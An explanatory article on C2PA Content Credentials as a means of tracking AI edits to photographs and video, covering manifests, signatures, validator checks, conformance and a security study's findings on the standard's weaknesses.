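# Content provenance metadata as a means of overseeing AI-modified media

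## What is provenance metadata, and what would it have to do to count as oversight?

Provenance metadata is information that accompanies a photograph, video or sound recording and describes where the file came from and how people or software have changed it since. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Records made to this standard are known publicly as Content Credentials, and engineers call a single record a manifest. A manifest contains assertions, which are individual statements about the file, such as which phone took the picture or which program removed an object with generative AI. A digital signature ties those statements to a signer and to the file.

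Interest in these records has grown because AI can now change part of a real recording and leave the rest alone. AI-modified media is media that began as a recording or as human work and that someone has partly altered with AI. Lawmakers and companies increasingly rely on provenance records to keep track of it. Whether the records are adequate for this depends a good deal on what happens to a file before it reaches the viewer.

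### One photograph, from camera to viewer

The C2PA explainer, the coalition's plain-language guide, describes the ideal path of a news picture. A photojournalist takes it with a camera that signs provenance metadata, edits it in software that does the same, and sends it to a photo editor, who makes more changes in another signing program. The picture then enters the news organisation's publishing system and goes out on social media. AI can now alter it at each of these stages.

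A phone can alter an image before the photographer sees it. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the Pixel 10 Pro's longest zoom, up to 100x, processes the shot with a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many AI image makers. For group portraits, the phone goes through up to 150 frames and, if no single frame flatters everyone, blends frames into one that does. This already makes it hard to say what counts as an unedited original. The owner can then type a request into Google Photos, such as removing reflections from a window or adding clouds to the sky, and the software makes the edit.

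Newsrooms also use pictures they did not take, which creates a different risk. After federal immigration agents shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis in January 2026, the cable channel MS NOW aired a portrait of him that an AI model had altered, making his shoulders look broader. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) recounts that the channel had taken the file from the internet without noticing the edit.

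Platforms also edit media. According to PPC Land, YouTube acknowledged in August 2025 that it had been using software to unblur and denoise some Shorts (its short videos) without telling their creators. YouTube insisted that this was only "traditional machine learning". The creators in TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* cared less about the term than about someone quietly changing their work.

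Viewers often share the media they receive, and they can spread a false detail without lying. After the Pretti shooting, a blurry video frame circulated in an AI-"enhanced" version in which some viewers saw a gun in Pretti's hand. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, identified the image as AI-enhanced in Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online*. Lead Stories (2026) checked the original footage frame by frame and found that an agent had already disarmed Pretti by that point. The US senator Dick Durbin displayed the enhanced image on the Senate floor. His office later told the news agency AFP, in a statement that Channels TV carried, that staff had not realised someone had edited it.

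### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file's bytes. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string, so two files with matching hashes are, for all practical purposes, identical. A program that makes a manifest stores the file's hash inside it, a link the standard calls a hard binding. C2PA's explainer compares the file and its manifest to two puzzle pieces that fit only each other.

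A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce the signature, anybody with the public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed statements since. To establish whose key it is, an organisation called a certificate authority issues a certificate vouching that the public key belongs to a particular company, device or program. Web browsers rely on the same type of certificate to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that the coalition keeps its own trust list of acceptable issuers because it wants only trusted parties to issue credentials for media. Software called a validator runs all of these checks.

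Older kinds of metadata have none of this. Cameras write Exif fields, such as the date, the exposure and often the location. Picture agencies fill in IPTC fields, such as the caption and the credit line. Anyone can rewrite these fields without leaving a trace, so *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), classes both kinds as non-secure. The C2PA standard lets a signer copy the same fields into the manifest. Copying a date doesn't make it more likely to be right, since a camera with a wrong clock will sign the wrong date, but a signer now vouches for it, and a later change should break the signature.

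A watermark here means a signal in the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice but that detection software can read. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and looks up in a database of known files, adding nothing to the file. Unlike a hash, which changes with the slightest edit, a good fingerprint stays the same after light editing. Software can use either a watermark or a fingerprint to find a manifest that has been separated from its file, a link the standard calls a soft binding.

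### Provenance is a different thing from truth

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a critical security analysis of C2PA, distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which concerns whether the content truthfully represents events in the world. C2PA's explainer instead defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. By that definition, a photograph of a staged riot taken with a signing camera would count as authentic even though it misrepresents what happened. The explainer does acknowledge that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true. Young and colleagues add that how far to trust a picture with valid provenance depends on how far one trusts its signer.

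A case from Minnesota shows what even a perfect provenance record would have left unanswered. On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears, just after federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church. The Homeland Security secretary's account had posted the same image with a neutral expression. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest and that she did not appear to cry at any point in more than seven minutes. Google's watermark detector initially flagged the White House version, according to The Intercept (2026). If the editing tool had signed its output, a reader could have learned that someone had altered the picture with AI, and perhaps found the earlier file, but would still have needed the husband's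 video to check whether she cried at some other moment of the arrest.

### From attributing pictures to disclosing AI

These provenance systems were first developed to attribute creative work and show that news reports had not been altered, not to police AI. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times Company and Twitter on 4 November 2019. Adobe's launch post, *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), describes a system in which creators would identify themselves and state how far they had modified their work. The post does not mention artificial intelligence. Microsoft and the BBC meanwhile led Project Origin, which grew out of news production and aimed to let audiences confirm that a report had reached them intact.

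The two efforts merged their technical work on 22 February 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA. The founding announcement (C2PA, 2021) mentions disinformation and content fraud. A draft specification followed in September 2021, and C2PA (2022) announced version 1.0 in January 2022. The first consumer camera to sign its photographs, Leica's M11-P, came out in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

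By then image generators had begun to attach the same records to their output, but to declare that no camera was involved. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded the coalition, describe disclosing AI-generated content as an expansion of a system that Microsoft researchers first prototyped to certify authentic news. In February, C2PA (2026) marked its fifth anniversary with version 2.3 and listed generative AI transparency and live video among the standard's uses.

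The change of purpose also changed who wants the record to survive. A newspaper that signs its own photographs benefits when readers find the signature, whereas someone passing off an AI-edited picture as untouched benefits if it is lost. A system built for the first case now has to work in the second as well. Young and colleagues expect the emphasis to return to certifying real recordings as synthetic media become most of what people see.

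### Why a modified photograph is harder than a fake one

The question "did AI make this?" covers most of what a viewer needs to know about a fully generated picture, because a yes means that no camera captured the scene. For a modified photograph the answer is "partly", which tells the viewer almost nothing. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three processes that detectors usually group together. Retouching restyles the whole image, for example by changing its colour temperature or background blur, while aiming to keep the people and objects as they were. Tampering changes the content in one place. Full synthesis involves no camera capture of the scene at all. They argue that a single "fake" label confuses how a picture was processed with whether it supports the factual claim someone is making with it.

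Detection software also seems to struggle more with partial edits. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a test of one pretrained detector on 400 images, half of them real, a quarter fully generated and a quarter AI-edited versions of real photographs. The detector did better on the fully generated pictures, and it could not indicate which region AI had touched in either case. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) reports that 22 of 24 detector set-ups judged a photograph with AI-edited clothing to be real, and 20 of 24 passed a genuine Mumbai street scene with an added bus. These are hand-picked failures, and 16 of the 24 set-ups also passed a fabricated disaster scene, so the examples show that detectors can miss edits but not how much more often they miss them than fully generated images.

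Even if a detector found every edit, somebody would still have to decide which ones require disclosure. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, notes that a draft EU code of March 2026 has separate icons for "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED" content but leaves open how much alteration triggers disclosure. Beauty filters and background extension are among the borderline cases. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, which count levelling a horizon, adjusting contrast and even colouring a black-and-white picture as standard editing, but not replacing a face or inserting or removing people in a way that changes the meaning.

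Filling in pixels for "enhanced clarity" is on the harmless side of that list, and the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti seemed to offer just that. But the guidelines' exemption excludes any edit that materially affects meaning, so the type of operation alone can't determine whether an edit is exempt. Someone has to compare the picture before and after. Li and colleagues' system can likewise classify a single image, but to describe what changed, it needs a trusted reference picture to compare with the suspect one.

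The best argument for provenance over detection is that a manifest can point to an earlier version of the file, which the standard calls an ingredient. In principle, the viewer could then compare the two versions, whereas a detector has to guess what changed. But according to C2PA's explainer, the manifest does not usually contain the ingredient's full data. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show where in the image the edits are and, when possible, thumbnails of the inputs.

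Google has responded to the failure of the AI-or-not division by sorting media into files that come with verifiable proof of how they were made and files that do not (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). The Pixel 10 camera app signs every photo it takes. Part of Google's reason is that labelling only synthetic pictures leads people to assume that unlabelled ones are free of AI. The scheme avoids this problem, but whoever opens the record must still judge whether an edit matters.

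### Four conditions for oversight

A provenance record lets outsiders oversee what AI has done to a piece of media only if four things hold:

1. Someone makes a record, and the record is truthful.
2. The record still accompanies the file when people see it.
3. Somebody reads the record and understands it.
4. The record leads to a party who bears consequences if the edit, or the record itself, misleads.

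A financial audit depends on the same four conditions, since the books must be honest and survive, someone competent must read them, and a firm must answer for their contents. This standard is stricter than the one C2PA set itself. The coalition describes an opt-in system that complements fact-checking and media literacy, and a signed record can be useful evidence to an investigator even if no ordinary viewer opens it. But oversight needs all four conditions at once. If each held for 80 per cent of files, independently of the others, about 41 per cent of files would meet all four.

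Making the record is voluntary. If a photographer crops a picture in a program that does not support credentials, the manifest does not record the crop, but the signature added by the next signing program covers the cropped picture. Many files never get a manifest, and a validator cannot tell whether a file without one came from an honest photographer with an old camera or a forger who avoided signing tools.

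*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove provenance records. When a record does survive, viewers have to look for it. Google Photos, for instance, displays credentials in an image's About panel. Young and colleagues found general confusion about what provenance tools are for, and a viewer who thinks a valid signature means the picture is true will be worse informed after reading the record.

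The standard does least to help hold people responsible for edits. Its core specification leaves out the identity of the people involved, though an optional extension can add it. On the Pixel 10, Google also gave every photograph its own key and certificate, so that nobody, including Google, can link a picture to its owner or to the owner's other pictures. This is a sensible protection for someone filming the police, but it means the signature confirms only that the app and phone are genuine and doesn't identify anyone who could answer for an edit. Sekwenz finds that legal responsibility for labelling is also spread across AI providers, deployers (those who use the systems professionally), platforms, uploaders and even recipients. In the Pretti cases, MS NOW and Durbin's office had to explain edits neither had made, because the public could see who had displayed the pictures.

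## How does a signed edit history record an AI change?

A C2PA edit history is a stack of signed records called manifests. Each time a signing program saves a changed file, it adds a new manifest and normally keeps the older ones. A photograph that has passed through a camera, an editing program and a newsroom's publishing system can carry three manifests. C2PA calls the stack a manifest store and the newest manifest the active manifest. Programs usually embed the store in the media file, but can also save it as a separate file.

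The coalition published the current version of the standard, 2.5, on 9 October 2026. The basic design of a manifest has stayed the same through several versions. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to recording AI edits, appeared in July and follows version 2.4, from April.

### Assertions, claim and signature

A program starts a manifest by writing the assertions. In C2PA's example of a picture fresh from a signing camera, these include the camera's details and GPS location, a thumbnail of the picture, and the hash that forms the hard binding. The program then writes a claim, which lists the assertions together with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with the signer's private key. In outline:

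```
hard binding = H(file, leaving out the manifest)
claim        = [H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), ...]
signature    = Sign(private key, claim)
```

Here H is the hash function, and the hard binding is one of the assertions. The program has to leave the manifest out of the file's hash, because the manifest contains that hash and a file cannot contain a hash of itself.

Each layer covers the one before it, so a forger who changes one layer must also change those after it. If someone repaints a face in a signed picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The forger can replace that hash, but this alters an assertion, so the assertion's own hash no longer matches the one in the claim. Correcting the claim breaks the signature, and making a new signature in the original signer's name requires the signer's private key.

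C2PA separates assertions that the signer created from those that the software gathered while building the claim, and the signer does not vouch for the gathered ones as strongly. A code sample in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* marks a capture time and the camera model, a Canon EOS R5, as "created: false". The signature still protects such details from later changes, but the signer may only have copied them from somewhere else.

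Manifests are binary data, which people cannot read directly. Software can convert them to JSON, a plain-text format, for reports and tests. The C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes this text as a derived view, not the authoritative cryptographic record. An auditor who wants to recheck a signature later needs to keep the media file as well as the JSON.

### The list of actions

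AI changes appear in an assertion that lists actions. The list must begin with "created", for a new file, or "opened", for a change to an existing one. An "opened" action refers to the earlier file as an ingredient. If that file has a manifest, the ingredient entry includes hashes of the manifest and its signature, so if someone later swaps in a different history, it won't match the hashes in the newer record. Further actions describe the changes, with names such as "cropped", "resized" and "edited".

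Ingredients can relate to the new file in different ways. A photograph that someone opened and altered is the new file's parent, while a logo pasted into the corner is a component. A prompt or reference picture given to an AI model is an input.

To mark AI's part in the work, C2PA uses the digital source type, a vocabulary from the news-technology body IPTC. C2PA lists three values for generative AI and a fourth for human work:

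| Digital source type | What it means |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A trained model made the whole item, without existing media as a main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model added to, corrected or enhanced existing media |
| compositeSynthetic | The item combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the changes |

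C2PA's own examples do not apply these definitions consistently. In one, an AI program enhances an existing file and records "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the value for something made entirely by a model. In another, a program uses generative AI to remove a tree from a photograph and records "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", which fits the table. The enhancement example makes sense if the value describes only what the action contributed. But software that picks a label from the value without checking the action and the ingredient would present an enhanced photograph as entirely AI-generated.

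The value also doesn't indicate the scale of the edit. Removing a speck of dust with generative fill and replacing a politician's face both count as composites.

The name of the action adds some information, but choosing it requires judgement. In the C2PA standard, "edited" covers editorial changes, defined as changes to the intent or meaning of the content. "Enhanced" covers changes such as noise reduction and sharpening, which are supposed to leave the meaning unchanged. A program has to choose a name when it saves the file, before anyone knows what the picture will be used to argue. Software that sharpened the blurry frame of Alex Pretti could have recorded the change as "enhanced" without anyone intending to deceive, even though the change added an apparent gun.

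The most useful field for an AI-modified picture marks the edited region. For an image, the program can record a rectangle, circle or polygon. For video, it can combine an area with a time span, as in C2PA's example of a speaker whose face AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds. For sound, it can record the start and end of a replaced phrase, and for a document, the paragraphs that a model wrote. The program can also add a plain-language description of the region, which in the tree example describes what used to be there. A display program could draw that example's marked rectangle, 415 by 390 pixels, over the picture.

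### What a signer must disclose about AI

Many of the details that would help an outsider judge an edit are optional. The guidance from July 2026 uses the conventional language of technical standards, in which "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice:

| Item | Rule for the signer |
|---|---|
| One hard binding in each standard manifest | Must |
| "Created" or "opened" as the first action | Must |
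| A reference to the earlier file after "opened" | Must |
| A digital source type for AI generation or an AI edit | Must |
| The time of the AI action and the program that performed it | Must |
| The edited region | Should, if the program can record it |
| Reference pictures given to the model | Should |
| The prompt and the model's settings | May |
| The name or identifier of the model | May |
| A person's or publisher's identity | May, through a separate specification |

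C2PA presents the document as guidance, and where it conflicts with the specification, the specification prevails.

Version 2.4 also provides a dedicated AI disclosure assertion. A signer can use it to name the model, give its scientific field and indicate how closely a person supervised the work, for instance that a person guided the model with prompts. The assertion is optional, and only the type of model is required when it is used.

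One reason to leave some of this optional is that prompts can contain personal information, and C2PA tells software makers to obtain the author's consent before embedding them. Another is that some editing tools do not work on clearly defined areas, so they have no exact region to record. But prompts can be very informative. The instruction "remove the police officer" shows what the editor wanted, which a record of the altered region would not.

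A validator can enforce some of the mandatory items, such as the presence of a hard binding and the correct first entry in the list of actions, but it cannot independently check how an edit was made. If a program uses generative fill and records "humanEdits", the manifest will still be well formed and its signature valid. Accurate disclosure of AI edits therefore depends on the honesty and competence of the software maker, and on whoever assesses the software before it receives a certificate.

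### A news photograph with a bystander removed

Consider an invented case. A photographer covers a demonstration with a camera that signs its pictures. She crops one of them in an editing program and uses generative fill to remove a man standing near the right-hand side. Her newspaper's publishing system then exports a smaller copy for the website. All three products support Content Credentials. In simplified form, the camera writes this:

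```
CAMERA MANIFEST
Actions:       created (source type: digital capture)
Metadata:      camera details, GPS location
Thumbnail:     small copy of the full scene
Hard binding:  hash of the 6000 x 4000 pixel file
Signature:     camera's certificate
```

The editing program checks that record, makes its changes and adds its own:

```
EDITING MANIFEST
Ingredient:    the camera file, as parent
               (hashes of the camera manifest and its signature)
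Actions:       opened the camera file
               cropped
               edited
                 time: 14:32, program: Example Editor 5.0
                 source type: compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
                 region: rectangle starting 80% across and 35% down,
                         10% wide and 50% high
                 description: person removed with generative fill
Hard binding:  hash of the 4800 x 3200 pixel file
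Signature:     editing program's certificate
```

The newspaper decides not to publish the photographer's exact position, and it adds a watermark:

```
NEWSROOM MANIFEST (active)
Ingredient:    the edited file, as parent
               (hashes of the editing manifest and its signature)
Actions:       opened the edited file
               resized
               published
Redacted:      metadata assertion in the camera manifest
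Soft binding:  identifier in the watermark
Hard binding:  hash of the 1200 x 800 pixel file
Signature:     publishing system's certificate
```

The active manifest lists no AI actions. A reader, or a platform's labelling software, has to follow the ingredient back to the editing manifest to find the generative fill. The same problem occurs when a person retouches a fully AI-generated picture. The source type in the newest manifest is "humanEdits", and the AI origin is in the previous manifest.

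The editing manifest gives the region in percentages, which C2PA prefers when someone may resize the file later. The rectangle starts 80 per cent of the way across from the left edge. That is 3,840 pixels in the edited picture, which is 4,800 pixels wide, and 960 pixels in the web copy, which is 1,200 pixels wide, so the rectangle covers the right place in both. If the program had recorded the position in pixels, a display program applying it directly to the web copy would put the rectangle outside the picture. Percentages would also fail if the newsroom cropped the picture again, unless the display program allowed for the crop.

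Redaction lets a later signer remove an assertion from an earlier manifest. The new claim declares the removal, so a validator can tell it from tampering. A signer can redact only whole assertions, so if the camera stored its model name and GPS location together, as in C2PA's example, the newspaper cannot remove the location without also losing the model name. The rules forbid redacting a list of actions or a hard binding, so the newspaper could not redact the entry about generative fill.

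The camera's thumbnail still shows the man whom the photographer removed, and it may be the only picture of the original scene that stays with the file. An outsider can compare it with the published version to see what AI took away. But if the aim was to protect the man from reprisals, the newspaper has good reason to redact the thumbnail. The record would then still disclose the removal, but readers could no longer use it to check the description against the earlier picture.

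If the newspaper wants to redact part of the record after exporting the picture, it can use an update manifest, which C2PA provides for changing the record without changing the picture.

A publisher can also shorten the history. C2PA advises developers that fewer manifests make validation easier, and the July guidance describes software that prunes or summarises older branches. The publisher can then indicate that AI was involved by putting a source type directly on the ingredient. The standard forbids combining this source type with a link to the ingredient's manifest, and validation fails if both are present. Pruning therefore replaces the editing program's signed account with the publisher's summary, which keeps the AI label but can omit the edited region and the description of the edit.

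The same field helps with pictures that never had a manifest. If the photographer had used an ordinary camera, the editing program could still open the file and sign its own changes. A validator would mark the camera file as having unknown provenance, which does not count as a failure. The same would have happened if MS NOW's publishing system had signed the altered portrait of Pretti that the channel took from the internet. The credential could have been valid without recording the AI edit.

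The soft binding, a watermark, lets software recover the manifests if they get lost. The publishing system has to insert the watermark before it computes the hard binding, because the watermark changes the pixels. It also stores the manifests in a database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository, where software can look them up by the watermark's identifier. A soft binding is a looser connection than a hard binding. If a website has recompressed the picture, its bytes have changed and the recovered hard binding will no longer match, so the reader learns only that the picture appears to descend from one with that history.

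### What a validator checks

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out the checks in order. For the demonstration picture they run as follows:

1. The validator finds the active manifest, which is the newsroom's.
2. It finds the claim inside that manifest.
3. It checks the signature on the claim and the certificate behind it.
4. It checks the time-stamp, a signed statement from a separate authority of when the signature existed.
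5. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
6. It compares each assertion with the hash in the claim, and applies the rules for particular assertions, such as the one about the first action.
7. It works back through the ingredients, from the editing manifest to the camera manifest.
8. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding.

Certificates expire, but a trusted time-stamp lets a validator establish years later that the signer's certificate was valid when the newspaper published the picture.

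The last check covers only the 1,200-pixel copy, because the larger files are not there to hash. C2PA defines the active manifest as the one whose content bindings a validator can test. The validator can confirm that nobody has altered the camera's record, but it can't confirm from the web copy alone that the editing program started with the camera's picture. For that, it relies on the check the editing program made when it opened the file. The software library documented in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0* has an optional field in the ingredient record for the results of such checks. An investigator with the original file could repeat the check independently.

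If everything matches, the reader gets one of two positive results. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that the record is intact and nobody has tampered with it or the content, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's free checking site, which the guidance recommends, also shows who signed the file, when, and with what tool.

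Suppose one byte of the picture, in the part of the file that the hash covers, changes after export. The first seven checks still succeed because the manifests are untouched. The last check fails, and the validator reports that the picture does not match its credential. This result does not show where the picture changed, or whether someone altered the shade of one pixel or replaced a face.

Validation fails at different points depending on which part of the record was changed. If someone alters a letter in "person removed with generative fill", the description no longer matches the hash in the editing manifest's claim, and the validator finds the mismatch when it checks the ingredients. If someone alters the newsroom's claim, the signature check fails. If someone deletes all the manifests, the result is "No Content Credentials found", the same as for a picture that never had any. C2PA recommends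 caution with both missing and invalid credentials, although millions of harmless pictures have none.

These checks establish that the record is intact, but C2PA's principles exclude any judgment about whether the edit history is good. Golaszewski and colleagues found weaknesses in the C2PA specification and advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

### Who can become a trusted signer

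C2PA adopted the established X.509 format for signers' certificates. To check the newsroom's certificate, the validator follows the chain back to the issuer and looks for that issuer on the trust list, which does not name individual cameras or programs. A separate list covers the authorities that issue time-stamps.

Products gain trusted status through the C2PA conformance programme, which the coalition started on 4 June 2025 and launched to the public that October. The programme assesses validators, certificate authorities, and products that generate manifests. Makers must show that a product implements the standard correctly and meets published security requirements. C2PA then adds it to a searchable public list; 54 products had passed by mid-May 2026. A certificate authority on the trust list can then issue the signing certificates.

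Companies can still implement the standard without going through the programme. C2PA suggests that buyers ask these vendors for a demonstration that covers whether other tools recognise the output and whether the product marks AI edits by default. A signature from one of these products can be intact and still not count as "trusted".

Before the programme existed, signers relied on an interim trust list based on an older trust model. C2PA closed it at the end of 2025. Under the plan Quinn (2025) presented to the IPTC's photo metadata conference, the list would accept no new entries from 1 January 2026, but existing certificates would work until they expired, and pictures signed while they were valid would remain trusted. A newspaper could therefore publish a picture in which the camera manifest depends on an interim certificate and the newsroom manifest on an official one. The deployment guidance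 defines "trusted" in terms of one signer, but the demonstration picture has three, so a careful reader should check the certificate behind the AI edit as well as the newest one.

The programme also grades how securely a product makes its records, using assurance levels that reflect how well the product protects its signing key and the software that uses the key. The Pixel 10 reached the top tier, according to Adobe's *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises*. Google calls this Assurance Level 2 and attributes it partly to the phone's security chip. If other software can reach a product's key, an intruder has a better chance of signing false records in the product's name, and the product should rank lower.

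The assurance level does not measure how much a product discloses. The standard allows a phone that protects its keys very well to leave out the edited region and the model's name.

### The tool's signature and the publisher's

In the demonstration picture, the signatures belong to a camera, an editing program and a publishing system. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the hardware or software vendor issues the signature on a C2PA manifest.

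The working group, which has since become the Coalition for Creator Claims and Attribution, designed a separate assertion for people and organisations. A photographer or newspaper first proves control of a digital identity. The software then prepares a short statement containing hashes of the assertions that the photographer or newspaper wants to endorse, and they sign it with their own credential. The software adds the result to the manifest as another assertion, which the product's signature covers along with the rest.

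The manifest has two signatures that support different conclusions. A reader can conclude from the product's signature that, for example, Example Editor 5.0 recorded a generative fill. The Creator Assertions Working Group intends the identity signature to show that the named party, such as a newspaper, authorised the work or took an active part in it. Moving the newspaper's name to a different set of assertions would break the identity signature.

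Whether the newspaper vouches for an AI edit depends on which assertions it endorses. If it adds its identity to the newsroom manifest and endorses only the list of actions there, it vouches for opening, resizing and publishing the picture, but not for removing the bystander, which is recorded in the editing manifest. To connect its name to that edit, the newspaper would also have to endorse the ingredient assertion, which contains the hash of the editing manifest, or the photographer would have to sign for the edit when she made it.

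## What does a valid credential prove?

When a validator accepts the newspaper's demonstration picture, a reader could conclude that nobody has altered the record since the products signed it, that the signers are the parties named in the certificates, and that the record is true, meaning that the photographer removed one man and nothing else. C2PA's cryptography supports the first two conclusions but not the third.

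*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes C2PA as a "declarative" system. The signature protects the signer's statements, but those statements may be false, by mistake or on purpose.

A file can also carry an intact manifest that is not its original one. *Authenticated Contradictions* mentions re-signing attacks, in which someone removes a manifest and attaches another with different assertions. The validator would correctly report the new manifest as unaltered. A reader could notice the switch only by checking whether the signer is the one they would expect, for instance whether a picture credited to a newspaper has the newspaper's signature.

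C2PA has not promised more than this. Its security documentation says that it aims to make tampering detectable and offers no protection against the complete removal of manifests. Products that display the records sometimes include a similar warning. Google Messages began showing Content Credentials in September 2026, and Sood (2026) explains in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the feature shows a file's history but not whether something is real or fake. But Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material, including an Adobe video, has sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. Their main criticism is more serious because it concerns the guarantees C2PA does make.

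### Two goals that C2PA claims and three that it does not

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published the study in April 2026 with co-authors at the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA). They examined the specification, several validators and the conformance programme. They also built a formal model of the core protocols, describing the exchanges between signer, time-stamp authority and validator mathematically, and used software to search for ways an adversary could interfere.

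They found two security goals in the specification and added three that they consider essential for any provenance system. According to the study, C2PA currently meets none of the five:

| Goal | Set by | What validators should achieve | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | Detect tampering with the record | They may accept a revoked certificate |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | Detect changes to the file, except in excluded bytes | They may accept a revoked certificate |
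| Time-stamp agreement | The study | Agree with the signer about the time | Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp |
| Validator consistency | The study | Reach the same result as other validators with the same version and trust lists | Missing version information and lenient rules |
| Strong file integrity | The study | Detect any change to the file | Excluded bytes can change unnoticed |

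Golaszewski and colleagues were more positive about claim integrity in a February summary of the work, two months before they reported that it fails. They wrote that signers and validators strongly agree about a claim's assertions, and that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with them evident. The difference seems to depend on whether the signer's key is safe. While it is, a forger can't change "person removed with generative fill" without breaking the signature. Once somebody else can use the key, they can sign whatever they like, and a validator that doesn't check for revocation will accept it. The study attributes the failure to the way C2PA combines the underlying cryptography, which it describes as battle-tested.

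### Revocation and privacy

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, usually because someone has stolen the key or a product has signed things it should not have. C2PA made checking for revocation optional because of privacy concerns. The standard allows only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator asks a server about a specific certificate. Whoever runs the server can then learn that somebody is examining a file signed with that certificate. On a Pixel 10, every photograph has its own certificate, so a request would correspond to a single picture.

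Golaszewski and colleagues would make the revocation check compulsory and allow certificate revocation lists, which the standard forbids. A validator would download the whole list and search it locally, so nobody would learn which certificate the reader was checking. The list could become very long if a phone maker had to revoke millions of single-use certificates, but that seems better than accepting forgeries.

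Skipping the revocation check also protects less privacy than one might expect. In *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, McCollum (2026) compared the security study with a human-rights analysis of C2PA. She reports that websites that verify uploaded files receive the whole file, its provenance record, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even software that checked files on the user's own device contacted a server every minute while the user was working. A journalist investigating a leaked picture with one of these tools has already revealed more than a revocation query would.

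### Dates, locations and records that expire

A time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it. Researchers did this to a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement stamp would presumably make a picture seem newer than it is. That could discredit a genuine photograph showing, say, that a bridge was already damaged before a storm. The proposed fix is to put time-stamped statements among the signed assertions, so that replacing them would break the signature.

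The standard lets signers leave parts of a file other than the manifest out of the hash. This allows someone to remove private details such as a GPS location later, but also to falsify them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the location in an excluded part, and when the team changed it, a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location with no warning. In the invented demonstration picture, the camera stored the location in an assertion, so the same change would have caused a mismatch. Golaszewski and colleagues propose using additional signatures for such removals instead of leaving bytes unprotected.

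The weakness undermines a common use of provenance, which is checking that an unedited picture comes from where its caption claims. It doesn't let anyone hide an AI edit, because the pixels remained protected in this example.

Validators can also give different results for the same file. The study found images that one tool marked valid and another marked invalid, and tools that gave conflicting answers about whether AI had generated an image. This happens partly because claims do not identify the version of the standard they follow and validators may ignore malformed fields. Tools also differ in which records they can read. According to Google, Google Photos supports Content Credentials versions 2.1 and 2.2 and doesn't read records stored separately from the file, so a newer tool may find a record that Google Photos can't interpret. The study would not count this as a failure, because its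 definition compares only validators that share a version and trust lists, but that distinction is unlikely to matter to a reader who gets two different answers.

A credential can stop validating even when nobody has changed the file. The Arizona Secretary of State's office, which oversees elections in the state, ran a C2PA pilot. One of its images validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in tools including the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site. The study attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a record like this could become unverifiable while the office still had to preserve it.

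Trusted time-stamps are supposed to prevent this, but they are optional and usually require a connection to the authority's server. Pixel 10 phones can produce them on the device, as Lynch and Hanna explain, so even a photograph taken out of network range can have one. An archive that needs its records to last for years should probably refuse files without a trusted time-stamp and keep its own log of each file's validation result on the day it arrived.

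### Repairs and responses

The study also criticises the programme that certifies products. C2PA sets security requirements for products that create manifests, but Golaszewski and colleagues found none for validators. They say certification relies mostly on companies' self-reporting, and that no one examines the source code or how the product behaves. They want independent security audits and consistent results across validators, and they want C2PA to protect the whole file, including metadata outside the manifest.

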